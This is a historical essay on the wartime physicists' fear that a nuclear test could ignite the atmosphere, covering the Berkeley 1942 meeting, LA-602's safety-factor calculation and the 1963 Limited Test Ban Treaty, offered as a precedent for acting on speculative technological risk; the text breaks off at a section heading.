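# Nuclear weapons as a precedent for acting on technological risk before harm: the fear of igniting the atmosphere and the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

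## The two cases and the physics needed to follow them

People cite two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons when they debate whether to act on the dangers of later technologies, including artificial intelligence, before any harm occurs. During the Second World War, physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

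The question is whether this history supports acting on a speculative risk, meaning a possible harm that people infer from theory but that nobody has yet seen happen. The term does not imply that the theory is right or wrong. The historian Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *An unearthly spectacle* that Americans were already speculating at the end of 1949 about the damage that bombs a thousand times stronger than the wartime ones could do, although no such bomb existed. The first hydrogen device went off in November 1952 and was about as powerful as they had supposed.

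"Acting" on a speculative risk can mean four things, which demand very different amounts of effort and sacrifice. People can discuss the risk, which takes little time but may make them look foolish. They can analyse it by quantifying the mechanism, identifying missing measurements and having someone else check the arithmetic. They can hold off on the dangerous step until the analysis is complete, but then someone has to bear the consequences of the delay. Or they can bind others by rules, which even people who reject the analysis must follow, and someone must be able to check that they do.

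A person can consistently favour some of these and oppose others. A physicist who thinks a catastrophe is almost certainly impossible may still find a week of calculation worthwhile but object to a year's delay. A historical case in which people analysed a risk is therefore evidence about analysis, and using it to support a moratorium or a treaty requires a further argument.

### The ignition concern and the test ban

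The ignition concern was that a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere or ocean. The physicist Edward Teller raised it at a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, before anyone had built a bomb. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe two feared reactions, in which nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse with one another or with hydrogen from water vapour. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, put the probability very low. The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945 and did not ignite the air. Teller and two co-workers wrote up the theoretical argument in a classified report the following year.

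The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), in *The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*, links the treaty to growing public concern over the health effects of testing and to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which the American and Soviet leaders wanted to slow the arms race. Fear of radioactivity was therefore only one of the motives for the treaty.

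The two cases differ most in their timing. Physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before anyone had set one off, relying almost entirely on theory. The treaty came after hundreds of explosions. The yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 550 tests by the end of 1962. A breakdown from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the Acronym Institute reprinted in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions* (1997), puts about 455 of those in the atmosphere or under water. By then radioactive debris had already contaminated the environment, and scientists were measuring it in air, rain and children's teeth. They still had to rely partly on inference to estimate how much illness it would cause.

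### Fission, fusion and the need for heat

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. A chemical explosive such as TNT releases energy by rearranging atoms without changing their nuclei. A nuclear explosive releases far more energy because it rearranges the protons and neutrons, and the forces between them are far stronger than those between atoms.

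Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. A neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones, the fission products. This releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Fusion is the joining of two light nuclei into a heavier one. According to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of an American government handbook on weapon effects, a pound of uranium or plutonium releases the energy of 8,000 tons of TNT if all of it splits, and a pound of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases the energy of 26,000 tons if all of it fuses.

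For single particles, physicists use a much smaller unit, the MeV, or million electronvolts. A chemical reaction typically yields a few electronvolts per molecule, while a single fission yields roughly 180 MeV and the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei yields up to 17.7 MeV. Physicists also express very high temperatures in MeV, because temperature measures how energetically particles move. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. The debris of a fission bomb reaches several tens of millions of degrees, or a few thousandths of an MeV.

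Fission needs no such heat. A neutron has no charge, so nothing repels it from the nucleus. Two nuclei, on the other hand, are both positive, and they push each other apart more strongly the closer they come. They fuse only if they get within a few millionths of a billionth of a metre, where the attractive nuclear force takes over. Bringing two nuclei with Z₁ and Z₂ protons to a distance r takes an energy of

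E = k Z₁ Z₂ e² / r

where e is the charge of one proton and k is a constant of electricity. Hydrogen has one proton and nitrogen has seven, so at equal distance two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei do. Nitrogen nuclei are also bigger and touch sooner, which takes back part of the difference. Even so, the barrier between them comes to between 8 and 9 MeV, while for two deuterium nuclei it is well under 1 MeV. This is why bomb designers turned to heavy hydrogen for fuel, and why they used a fission bomb to heat it. The ignition concern grew out of the same thought: if a fission bomb can light deuterium, one has to ask what else it might light.

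Heat gives nuclei the speed to approach each other. In the sun, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they collide at around ten million degrees. That is still far too cool for a typical pair to get over the barrier. HyperPhysics' *Coulomb Barrier for Fusion* describes tunnelling, the quantum effect that lets them fuse anyway. A particle has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. This chance shrinks steeply as the energy falls or the charges grow. The particles of a hot gas also move at different speeds, and the unusually fast ones account for most of the fusion.

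Fusion therefore has no sharp starting temperature. Some nitrogen nuclei will fuse in any sufficiently hot air, so the fact that a bomb cannot heat air to the height of the barrier is not enough to rule out ignition. Physicists also have to calculate the fusion rate.

### When a reaction keeps itself going

The central quantity in that work is the cross section, which expresses as an area how likely two particles are to react when they meet. One can picture the target nucleus as a disc facing the incoming particle, with a reaction whenever the particle hits the disc. If most close encounters end in a bounce, the disc is smaller than the real nucleus. Cross sections are measured in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, about the area of a large nucleus seen from the front.

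In a gas with n target nuclei per cubic centimetre, a nucleus moving at speed v reacts on average nσv times a second, where σ (sigma) is the cross section. If each reaction yields an energy Q, the heating per nucleus is

nσvQ

with σv averaged over all the speeds present in the gas. The density of air gives n, tables of nuclear masses give Q, and the temperature fixes the spread of speeds. That leaves σ. Theory could supply only an estimate of it, and as Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody had measured it for the reactions in question when the Trinity test took place.

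Heating alone does not make a reaction self-sustaining. A fission chain continues only if each fission releases enough neutrons to cause, on average, at least one more, after allowing for neutrons that escape or that other nuclei absorb. A fusion reaction spreads only if it releases enough energy for the fusing material to heat its surroundings faster than it cools. A match held to a wet log burns a little of the bark, but the water carries off heat faster than the burning bark supplies it, so the bark stops burning when the match goes out.

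Very hot air loses energy mainly through radiation. When nuclei deflect the fast electrons around them, the electrons give off X-rays, which leave the heated region without warming it further. Fusion can spread only where the reactions release more energy than is lost this way. A larger bomb may heat more air, or make it hotter, but it adds energy only once. After that, the reaction can continue only if fusion in each new layer of air releases more energy than the layer loses.

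### Yield

The energy of a nuclear explosion is its yield, which physicists state as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. Yield has to be estimated from other measurements. The official figure for Trinity was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 kilotons from 1963. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) explains how chemists at Los Alamos more recently made a new estimate from the green glass that the explosion had formed out of the desert floor. They measured a tiny excess of certain kinds of molybdenum, left by the decay of fission products, and used it to calculate how many plutonium atoms had split. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby and colleagues, 2021) reports the resulting yield as 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2.

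Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, about 600 times as much as Trinity. The largest Soviet test, over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic in October 1961, yielded 50 megatons, about 2,000 times as much as Trinity.

The number of tests is a poor guide to how much energy they released, because yields vary so much. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counts 543 atmospheric tests by all countries between 1945 and 1980, with a combined yield of 440 megatons. According to its *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the 25 largest tests account for nearly two thirds of that yield.

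### How fallout forms and reaches people

Fallout is radioactive material that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion, whether near the test or across the world. Most of the danger comes from fission products, so it depends on both the total yield and the share of that yield that comes from fission. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb drew about 97 per cent of its energy from fusion, so it produced unusually little fallout for its size. Fission produced roughly 189 of the 440 megatons that countries exploded in the atmosphere.

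The height of the explosion matters just as much. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, another chapter of the American handbook, explains how fallout forms. The whole weapon first turns to vapour inside the fireball, then the vapour condenses into particles as the fireball rises and cools. If the fireball has touched the ground, it has also sucked up large quantities of earth, and the fission products condense onto the grains. The heavier grains come down within a day, mostly within a few hundred miles downwind, and are called early, or local, fallout. If the explosion is high enough to keep the fireball off the ground, there is little earth to coat, and the debris stays in much finer particles that disperse widely. The handbook reports no fallout injuries at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs exploded more than 1,600 feet up.

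The finest particles make up worldwide fallout. A large explosion lifts them into the stratosphere, above the weather, where they can remain for a few months to two years before they sink into the lower air and rain washes them out. Debris from one year's tests was therefore still falling the next year. It also fell unevenly, because a shower passing through a radioactive cloud can leave a patch of ground far more contaminated than the land around it.

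Material on the ground then irradiates people from outside, and they also take some in by breathing, eating and drinking. Iodine-131, which decays within weeks, settles on pasture where cows graze and passes through their milk into people's thyroid glands, above all in children. Strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, enters crops and milk, and the body takes it up into bones and teeth as it does calcium. UNSCEAR finds that, for the world as a whole, radiation from the ground generally contributed the most to each year's dose.

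In an underground explosion, the rock traps the debris and stops this sequence near its start. The United Nations notes that a fully contained test gives off negligible fallout, while one that vents to the surface can release a considerable amount.

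## 1939 to 1945: how the ignition worry arose and was examined before the first test

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Three years before anyone asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, physicists in New York were arguing over how to treat a danger that might not exist. In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. He thought the fragments would very likely give off neutrons, and that enough neutrons would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. He expected war and wanted to keep the idea from the Germans, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, to keep it secret.

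Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with Rabi to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi explained that there was only a "remote possibility" that neutrons would be emitted and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

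Rabi did not dispute the number, but he disagreed with the conclusion Fermi drew from it. Szilard remembered that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats these as two different standards. He writes that in ordinary science, a conservative researcher assumes that a result will not overturn accepted theory or greatly change the world. When the stakes are high, he writes, a conservative person assumes that things may be more dangerous than the best estimate implies. The first approach protects against false alarms and the second against missed dangers, and one cannot follow both at once.

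Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group also found them, with a different experiment. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history page, gives the result as about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. Within two months, experiments had confirmed the release of neutrons, the first half of the possibility Fermi had called remote.

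The precautions went less well. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the papers, and Fermi, who wanted to publish, accepted the majority's decision. Then a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its own discovery of the neutrons, and Fermi decided that secrecy no longer made sense. Szilard thought the French would eventually agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their work, but the head of the Columbia department decided that the papers should be published. The French published a count of the neutrons on 22 April, and Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later. One team's refusal to join was enough to end the restraint. The exchange in Fermi's office is known from Szilard's memory, and events had proved his side right, so his wording may be sharper than what was said.

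### Berkeley, July 1942

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group to Berkeley to go over the theory of the bomb. Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, had just taken charge of the US bomb programme's research on the weapon itself. *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), lists nine people: Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Teller, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson. They had come to discuss fission but spent a considerable part of the meeting on fusion.

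In 1941, after a lunch in New York, Fermi wondered aloud to Teller whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium. According to Fitzpatrick (1999), in *Igniting the Light Elements*, Teller first concluded that it could not. Early in 1942 he was in Chicago without a formal assignment, and he and Konopinski set out to prove this properly, but their calculation indicated that it could. Teller presented the result about two days into the Berkeley meeting. Serber, Frankel and Nelson seemed to have the fission problems in hand, so the others were happy to turn to fusion. The proposed fusion weapon became known as the Super.

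The ignition concern came directly out of the Super, a plan to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium. Bethe explained the connection in a 1991 interview, which the journalist Horgan (2015) printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei could collide and form oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy, and the reaction might spread. The question looked less far-fetched then than it does now because the group believed that liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, though they later found that it was very difficult.

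Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Accounts differ on how long this took him. According to John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe came back an hour later and said "rubbish". Serber described a general pattern to Fitzpatrick, in which Teller arrived every morning with a bright idea and Bethe refuted it overnight. Bethe gave Horgan no figure, but said that Teller was very quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer after returning from a trip to see his superior. All these accounts describe the check as short, but they date from long afterwards.

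Bethe's most quoted remark on the subject is that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, an article by the science writer Philip Ball, applies the remark to the burning of the air, but Fitzpatrick applies it to the Super. It is therefore poor evidence that Bethe immediately dismissed ignition. He objected to the Super because Teller had left out the inverse Compton effect, in which fast electrons pass their energy to light, which carries it away. This loss grows rapidly with temperature.

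The check Bethe described to Horgan also covers only part of the ignition concern. A good theorist can quickly show that nitrogen nuclei hardly ever react at the temperature of a fission bomb. It takes much more work to compare heating with energy losses at every temperature, including those a later, hotter weapon might reach.

### Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan

Oppenheimer took Teller's question to Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and so had overall responsibility for the physics of the bomb. In Bethe's telling, Oppenheimer got "quite excited" and called it a terrible possibility, and Bethe did his calculation while he was away or about to leave. Compton met his train and drove him to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan, according to Wiescher and Langanke. (Nautilus has Oppenheimer coming from Los Alamos in July 1943, but Bethe's account and theirs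 both put the journey in the summer of 1942.)

Compton was the obvious person to see, both for his position and for his expertise. He had won the Nobel Prize for his work on how light and electrons scatter off each other, the physics that governs how fast a very hot gas cools. Fitzpatrick reports that Oppenheimer also told him about the Super, and Compton's own account of the conversation, as Nautilus retells it, starts with the energy of fusion and then turns to the danger. A weapon of a new order of magnitude was reason enough for the journey, so Oppenheimer's trip across half the continent does not show that he thought ignition likely.

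Compton described the meeting in his 1956 book *Atomic Quest*. He recalled that he and Oppenheimer concluded they would need further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. In his best-known sentence on the subject, he wrote that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The same words appear in an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, which is also the source of the often-repeated odds of three in a million. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations match the book almost word for word and questions how much of the interview took place, so the two texts should probably be treated as a single source.

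Bethe remembered the affair as "absolute nonsense" and said in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go to Michigan. His account and Compton's conflict less than their tone suggests, because Compton was describing a conversation between people who did not yet have a convincing answer, while Bethe was describing the answer. Compton was responsible for the physics of the bomb and had heard the alarm in person, but according to what Bethe told Horgan, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's much better ones. Bethe said this was why Compton still had the idea "spooking in his mind" after the war.

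Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Compton was writing for the public, 14 years later. Bethe was speaking after 49 years, was tired of the subject and hoped to "kill it once more", and he misdated Compton's interview by more than a decade. Bethe is much the better witness on the physics, since he did the calculation, but Compton is better placed to say how seriously he and Oppenheimer took the matter that summer, because he was there.

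The project continued, although Compton's sentence about the Nazis reads like a rule for when to stop. Trinity was three years away, so there was not yet a dangerous step to hold back from, and physicists could examine the question alongside their other work without delaying the bomb. Before the test, nobody did the experiments that Compton remembered calling for, at least not on the nitrogen reaction.

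### What is known of the work from 1943 to 1945

Konopinski took up the question at Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943. Bethe called him "a very good calculator" and said Teller deserved credit for putting him on it. Konopinski and a colleague, whose name the transcriber of the 1991 interview could not make out, wrote "one or two very good papers" that showed in detail why the air would not burn.

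One of these must be the report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, a year after Trinity. The other may be an earlier report by Konopinski and Teller, apparently from 1943, which later writers cite as LA-001. It remains unpublished and is known only from references to it. The number is a little doubtful, because LA-1 is the *Los Alamos Primer*, the notes from Serber's lectures to newcomers in April 1943, and somebody may have confused the two. Without LA-001 it is impossible to say which reactions Konopinski and Teller considered before the test, what cross sections they assumed or how large a margin they found.

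The fullest official account is a page in the *Manhattan District History*. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, states that the possibility of ignition received the most careful attention "in the early period of the project", and that this included the light elements of the earth's crust as well as the air. A reaction between nitrogen nuclei turned out to be the easiest to start, if any could start at all. The calculation then used two assumptions that made ignition look more likely: that two nitrogen nuclei react only in the most energetic of the several possible ways, and that the cross section has the largest value theory allows.

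Even so, the air lost energy faster than fusion could supply it, however hot they assumed it to be. At 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times what physicists thought necessary to ignite deuterium, and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb. Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. He also cited the general stability of matter in the universe as evidence against such a catastrophe, though he admitted that almost nothing was known about why some stars explode.

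The choice of the largest possible cross section mattered because fusion measurements during these years surprised physicists. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) describes how physicists at Purdue University measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, in 1943. They found it so likely that, one of them recalled, Bethe "for a time" did not believe them. A second measurement, at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, reached lower energies and gave a cross section about 100 times that of deuterium with itself. The cause was a resonance that nobody could have predicted without measuring it. The two nuclei meet at almost exactly the energy of an excited state of the nucleus they form, which makes them far more likely to react.

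A best guess at the nitrogen cross section would have been open to the same kind of surprise. An upper limit is much safer, provided the theory behind it is sound. The good theorists in the Berkeley group had already been badly wrong about fusion. In August 1942 Oppenheimer summed up the group's work on the Super by writing that there was one method "that can be guaranteed to work", but building a hydrogen bomb took another ten years. That mistake made fusion look easier than it was, so correcting it made the ignition of the air less plausible.

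It is uncertain how much of the work Hawkins describes was done before Trinity. He names no author for the calculation, and he signed his preface on 6 August 1946, eight days before the date on the written report. He could have been summarising work from 1943 or work that his colleagues were just finishing.

One letter from soon after the war suggests that the wartime margin felt thinner than Bethe later made it sound. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that the Super would ignite the atmosphere. He said the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was trying to win support for the Super, so it suited him to make the earlier uncertainty look large. But he had also raised the ignition question and supervised the work on it, and he was writing to a colleague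 who had been at Trinity three months earlier.

### Fermi's bets and Conant's fright

On the night before the test, the physicists were far more confident that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere than they were about its yield. In a betting pool on the yield, with a reported entry fee of one dollar, Oppenheimer guessed 300 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000, Teller 45,000 and Norman Ramsey zero. This disagreement had little bearing on the risk of ignition. The yield depended on how well the bomb compressed its plutonium and how long the metal held together. Ignition depended on whether burning nitrogen could release energy faster than it lost it, and that did not depend on how well the bomb worked.

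According to Bethe, Fermi proposed a different bet, on "whether the atmosphere will be set on fire by this test", and a few people may have taken it. In other versions he also gave odds on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe was certain that Fermi did not believe in the danger and was trying to relieve the tension. The terms support Bethe's view, since nobody could have collected winnings if the world had ended. The joke shows that people at the test site knew of the idea three years after Berkeley and could laugh about it. Bethe himself was worried that morning about the initiator, a small part he had helped to design that supplied the first neutrons.

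James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, wrote down his impressions of the Trinity test the following afternoon. Wellerstein (2012) reproduces his notes in *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)*. Conant was lying face down ten miles from the bomb, looking away from it. He had expected a quick flash. Instead a white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, and his "instantaneous reaction" was that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility that people had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". He rolled over, looked through his dark glass and saw a fireball, enormous but limited. At the end of his notes he compared the light to the end of the world and wondered whether his impression was only "premature on a time scale of years".

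Wellerstein comments that the project took the threat less seriously than later accounts suggest, and he finds it unsurprising that the fear returned to Conant in a moment of awe. Conant, a chemist and administrator, knew that the physicists had considered ignition and rejected it, and their verdict satisfied him until he saw something he had not expected. His fright suggests that a conclusion accepted on trust can be shaken by a surprise, though it is little evidence of how likely ignition was.

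### Who knew, and who decided

No vote or formal ruling on the ignition concern is known from these years. The theorists satisfied themselves about the risk, and the test went ahead when the bomb was ready. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, argues in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there is no evidence that the scientists raised the concern with the civilian authorities.

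Taken literally, this goes too far, because Conant was a civilian official and his notes show that he knew. The claim is stronger if it is limited to the president and his cabinet. The closest thing to a test of that version is a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, which Fitzpatrick's notes date to 30 September 1944. In it, Conant and Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, told Stimson that a fission bomb might set off a reaction "which has never taken place on this earth" and so produce a "super-super bomb". The passage that Fitzpatrick quotes presents fusion only as a way the bomb might be made more powerful, and does not mention any worry about igniting the atmosphere.

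The lack of a written record is weak evidence that nobody told Stimson or President Roosevelt about the ignition worry, because someone could have mentioned it in conversation. Oppenheimer took the question to Compton in person, and their lakeside conversation might be unknown if Compton had not written his memoirs. If nobody did tell Stimson or Roosevelt, the reason may have been innocent. By 1944 the physicists regarded the question as closed, and advisers do not usually brief a minister on disasters they believe impossible.

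Ord has other objections to the procedure. He credits the team with taking the idea seriously and putting first-rate people on it, which some scientific teams would not have done. But secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper does. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. And Ord doubts that a handful of people from one nation had the right to decide for everyone else that their checking had been thorough enough.

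Part of this was hard to avoid in 1943. The army wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. The scientists insisted on free discussion inside Los Alamos, and colleagues there did criticise one another, but they were allowed to consult hardly anyone outside the laboratory. Ord suggests two remedies, however, that would not have required telling an outsider: a "red team" ordered to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a second group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch. Instead, Teller raised the danger and then assigned the detailed calculation to Konopinski, his partner in the first work on the Super. Bethe came closest to being an independent critic, but he made only a quick check.

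### Speer's story about Heisenberg and Hitler

A similar fear reportedly reached the top of the German government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be sure of controlling fission once it started, or whether the reaction might keep spreading. They spoke in 1942, the year of the Berkeley meeting, and Heisenberg gave him no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star, and sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

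Speer was worried about runaway fission, a different reaction from the one Teller had in mind and an easier one to rule out, since ordinary rock and air contain far too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Ord takes the story to show that German scientists "also considered" the possibility, but Speer reports only his own question and an inconclusive reply from Heisenberg. Heisenberg may never have calculated anything, or he may have been talking about controlling a reactor and been misunderstood by Speer, who had no training in physics. Speer's account does not show that Hitler was told of the danger while Roosevelt was not, or that Hitler gave up the bomb because of it.

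The story also depends on a single witness, Speer, who published it in English in 1970 after serving 20 years for war crimes and had good reason to portray himself as the sober man in Hitler's circle. His exchange with Heisenberg is believable enough, because a layman might well ask such a question and a careful physicist might well avoid giving a guarantee. Hitler's mood and jokes are much harder to check. Nautilus attributes the failure of the German bomb project to the scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket. Speer himself quotes Hitler as saying that it would be a long time before the scientists set the world alight, and that he would certainly not live to see it.

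## 1945 to the 1950s: the written calculation and the measurements that followed

The Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, numbered LA-602, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, though many retellings present it as the calculation that cleared the test. Emil Konopinski and Edward Teller wrote it with Cloyd Marvin, whom Wiescher and Langanke describe as a local technician. The report stayed secret until 1979.

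LA-602 is the fullest version of the argument that anyone outside the laboratories has seen, so people tend to use it in place of the missing wartime work. The reasoning in 1945 was probably similar but, judging by at least one number, not identical.

The three physicists knew they lacked important measurements, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever a point seemed doubtful, and asked whether the air would still fail to burn. This method gives no probability. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains neither an estimate of the risk nor any results from which one could be derived, so any quoted odds of igniting the atmosphere must come from another source.

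### The reaction most to be feared

Air consists mainly of nitrogen and oxygen, with a little argon and traces of other gases. Oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei, so rearranging them yields comparatively little energy. The concern was therefore that nitrogen could act as the fuel.

Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The reaction that releases the most energy, about 27 MeV, merges them into a single silicon nucleus and emits a gamma ray. But this reaction is rare, and the gamma ray escapes the hot region without heating it. Far more often, the merged nucleus immediately breaks apart into a heavy fragment and a light one. The most energetic of these break-ups produces magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released that much, although many would release less.

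They also considered hydrogen. Air normally contains little of it, but a large explosion over the sea would raise clouds of steam. A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, which is a smaller target, and its cross section with nitrogen is at most about 1 barn. The proton reaction that gives a useful amount of energy also needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than 0.4 per cent of natural nitrogen. The products of one fusion could also react with more nitrogen. The physicists had measurements of these reactions, at least up to energies of a few MeV. The cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles on nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn, too little to change the result.

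### An upper limit in place of a measurement

The three authors lacked the nitrogen measurement they needed, so they used the largest value that seemed physically reasonable, assuming that the nuclei react every time they touch. Two nitrogen nuclei touch when their centres are about 8 millionths of a billionth of a metre apart, and a disc with that radius has an area of about 2 barns.

They then did the calculation in two ways. The more extreme version used a cross section of 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other electrically. The other version used 2 barns for collisions energetic enough to overcome that repulsion, which takes about 8.5 MeV, and reduced the figure for slower collisions according to the physicist George Gamow's 1928 theory of tunnelling.

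This limit is one of the stronger parts of the argument, even after the surprise over deuterium and tritium, because quantum mechanics sets a maximum size for a resonance. That maximum depends on the wavelength of the colliding particles, which is long for light, slow nuclei and short for heavy, fast ones. Deuterium and tritium react at such low energy that a single resonance can add several barns. For two nitrogen nuclei near the top of their barrier, it can add only a few tenths of a barn. An unknown resonance was therefore unlikely to raise the total much above 2 barns.

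### Energy gained against energy lost

Once the cross section is fixed, the heating rate per nucleus can be calculated as ½nσvQ, where n is the density of nuclei, σ the cross section, v the speed and Q the energy released per reaction. The half appears because each reaction uses up two nitrogen nuclei.

Air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. At a temperature of 10 MeV they approach each other at about 6 per cent of the speed of light. With a cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus would then react at a rate of about 150,000 times a second, and the gain comes to 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. At other temperatures T, in MeV, the constant cross section gives

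gain ≈ 0.42 √T million MeV per second.

Air this hot would consume its nitrogen in a few millionths of a second if it could stay hot.

The heated air cools mainly by emitting X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, when its electrons are deflected. The cooling rate depends on the electrons' temperature, and this part of the calculation is delicate. The fragments from a fusion reaction share their energy much more readily with other nuclei than with electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. The nuclei therefore heat up first and pass energy to the electrons more slowly. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at only a few tenths of an MeV.

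Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy lost to radiation with the energy gained from fusion at each nuclear temperature, and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It is in the thousands in the cooler part of the range and falls steeply as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The loss always exceeds the gain, so on these assumptions air has no ignition temperature.

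The authors called the fall in the safety factor disquieting. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes most of the report's abstract but omits the sentence about this fall, which makes the result look more reassuring than the authors found it. With a safety factor of 1.6, the margin would disappear if the true radiation loss were nearly 40 per cent lower than they calculated, unless their overestimates of the energy produced made up for the difference.

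A temperature of 10 MeV, however, is thousands of times higher than that of a fission bomb's debris. At the temperature of the debris, Gamow's theory reduces the cross section by more than a hundred powers of ten. Whether the lowest safety factor was 1.6 or 1.2 therefore mattered only if somebody could build a device that heated air to far higher temperatures than any known weapon did.

### A clue to the wartime calculation

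Hawkins's margin of 60 at 3 MeV, in the official history of Los Alamos, cannot have come from LA-602. At 3 MeV the formula above gives a gain of about 0.7 million MeV per second, so a margin of 60 would require a loss of more than 40 million. That is about 20 times the loss in LA-602 at 10 MeV, even though air radiates less at 3 MeV than at 10 MeV. Allowing for the barrier lowers the gain, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

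The most likely explanation is that the earlier calculation assumed the electrons were as hot as the nuclei. Electrons at 3 MeV would radiate roughly 50 times as much energy as fusion supplied, which is close to Hawkins's figure. LA-602 allowed for cooler electrons, which radiate less energy, so its safety margin was much smaller.

If this is right, Hawkins was describing older work, quite possibly the calculation that satisfied the physicists before Trinity. Their stated margin would then have been too large in the one place where they believed they were being cautious. The mistake would have been harmless, since Trinity came nowhere near 3 MeV. But the arithmetic shows only that the two results rest on different assumptions.

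### How much air a bomb would have to heat

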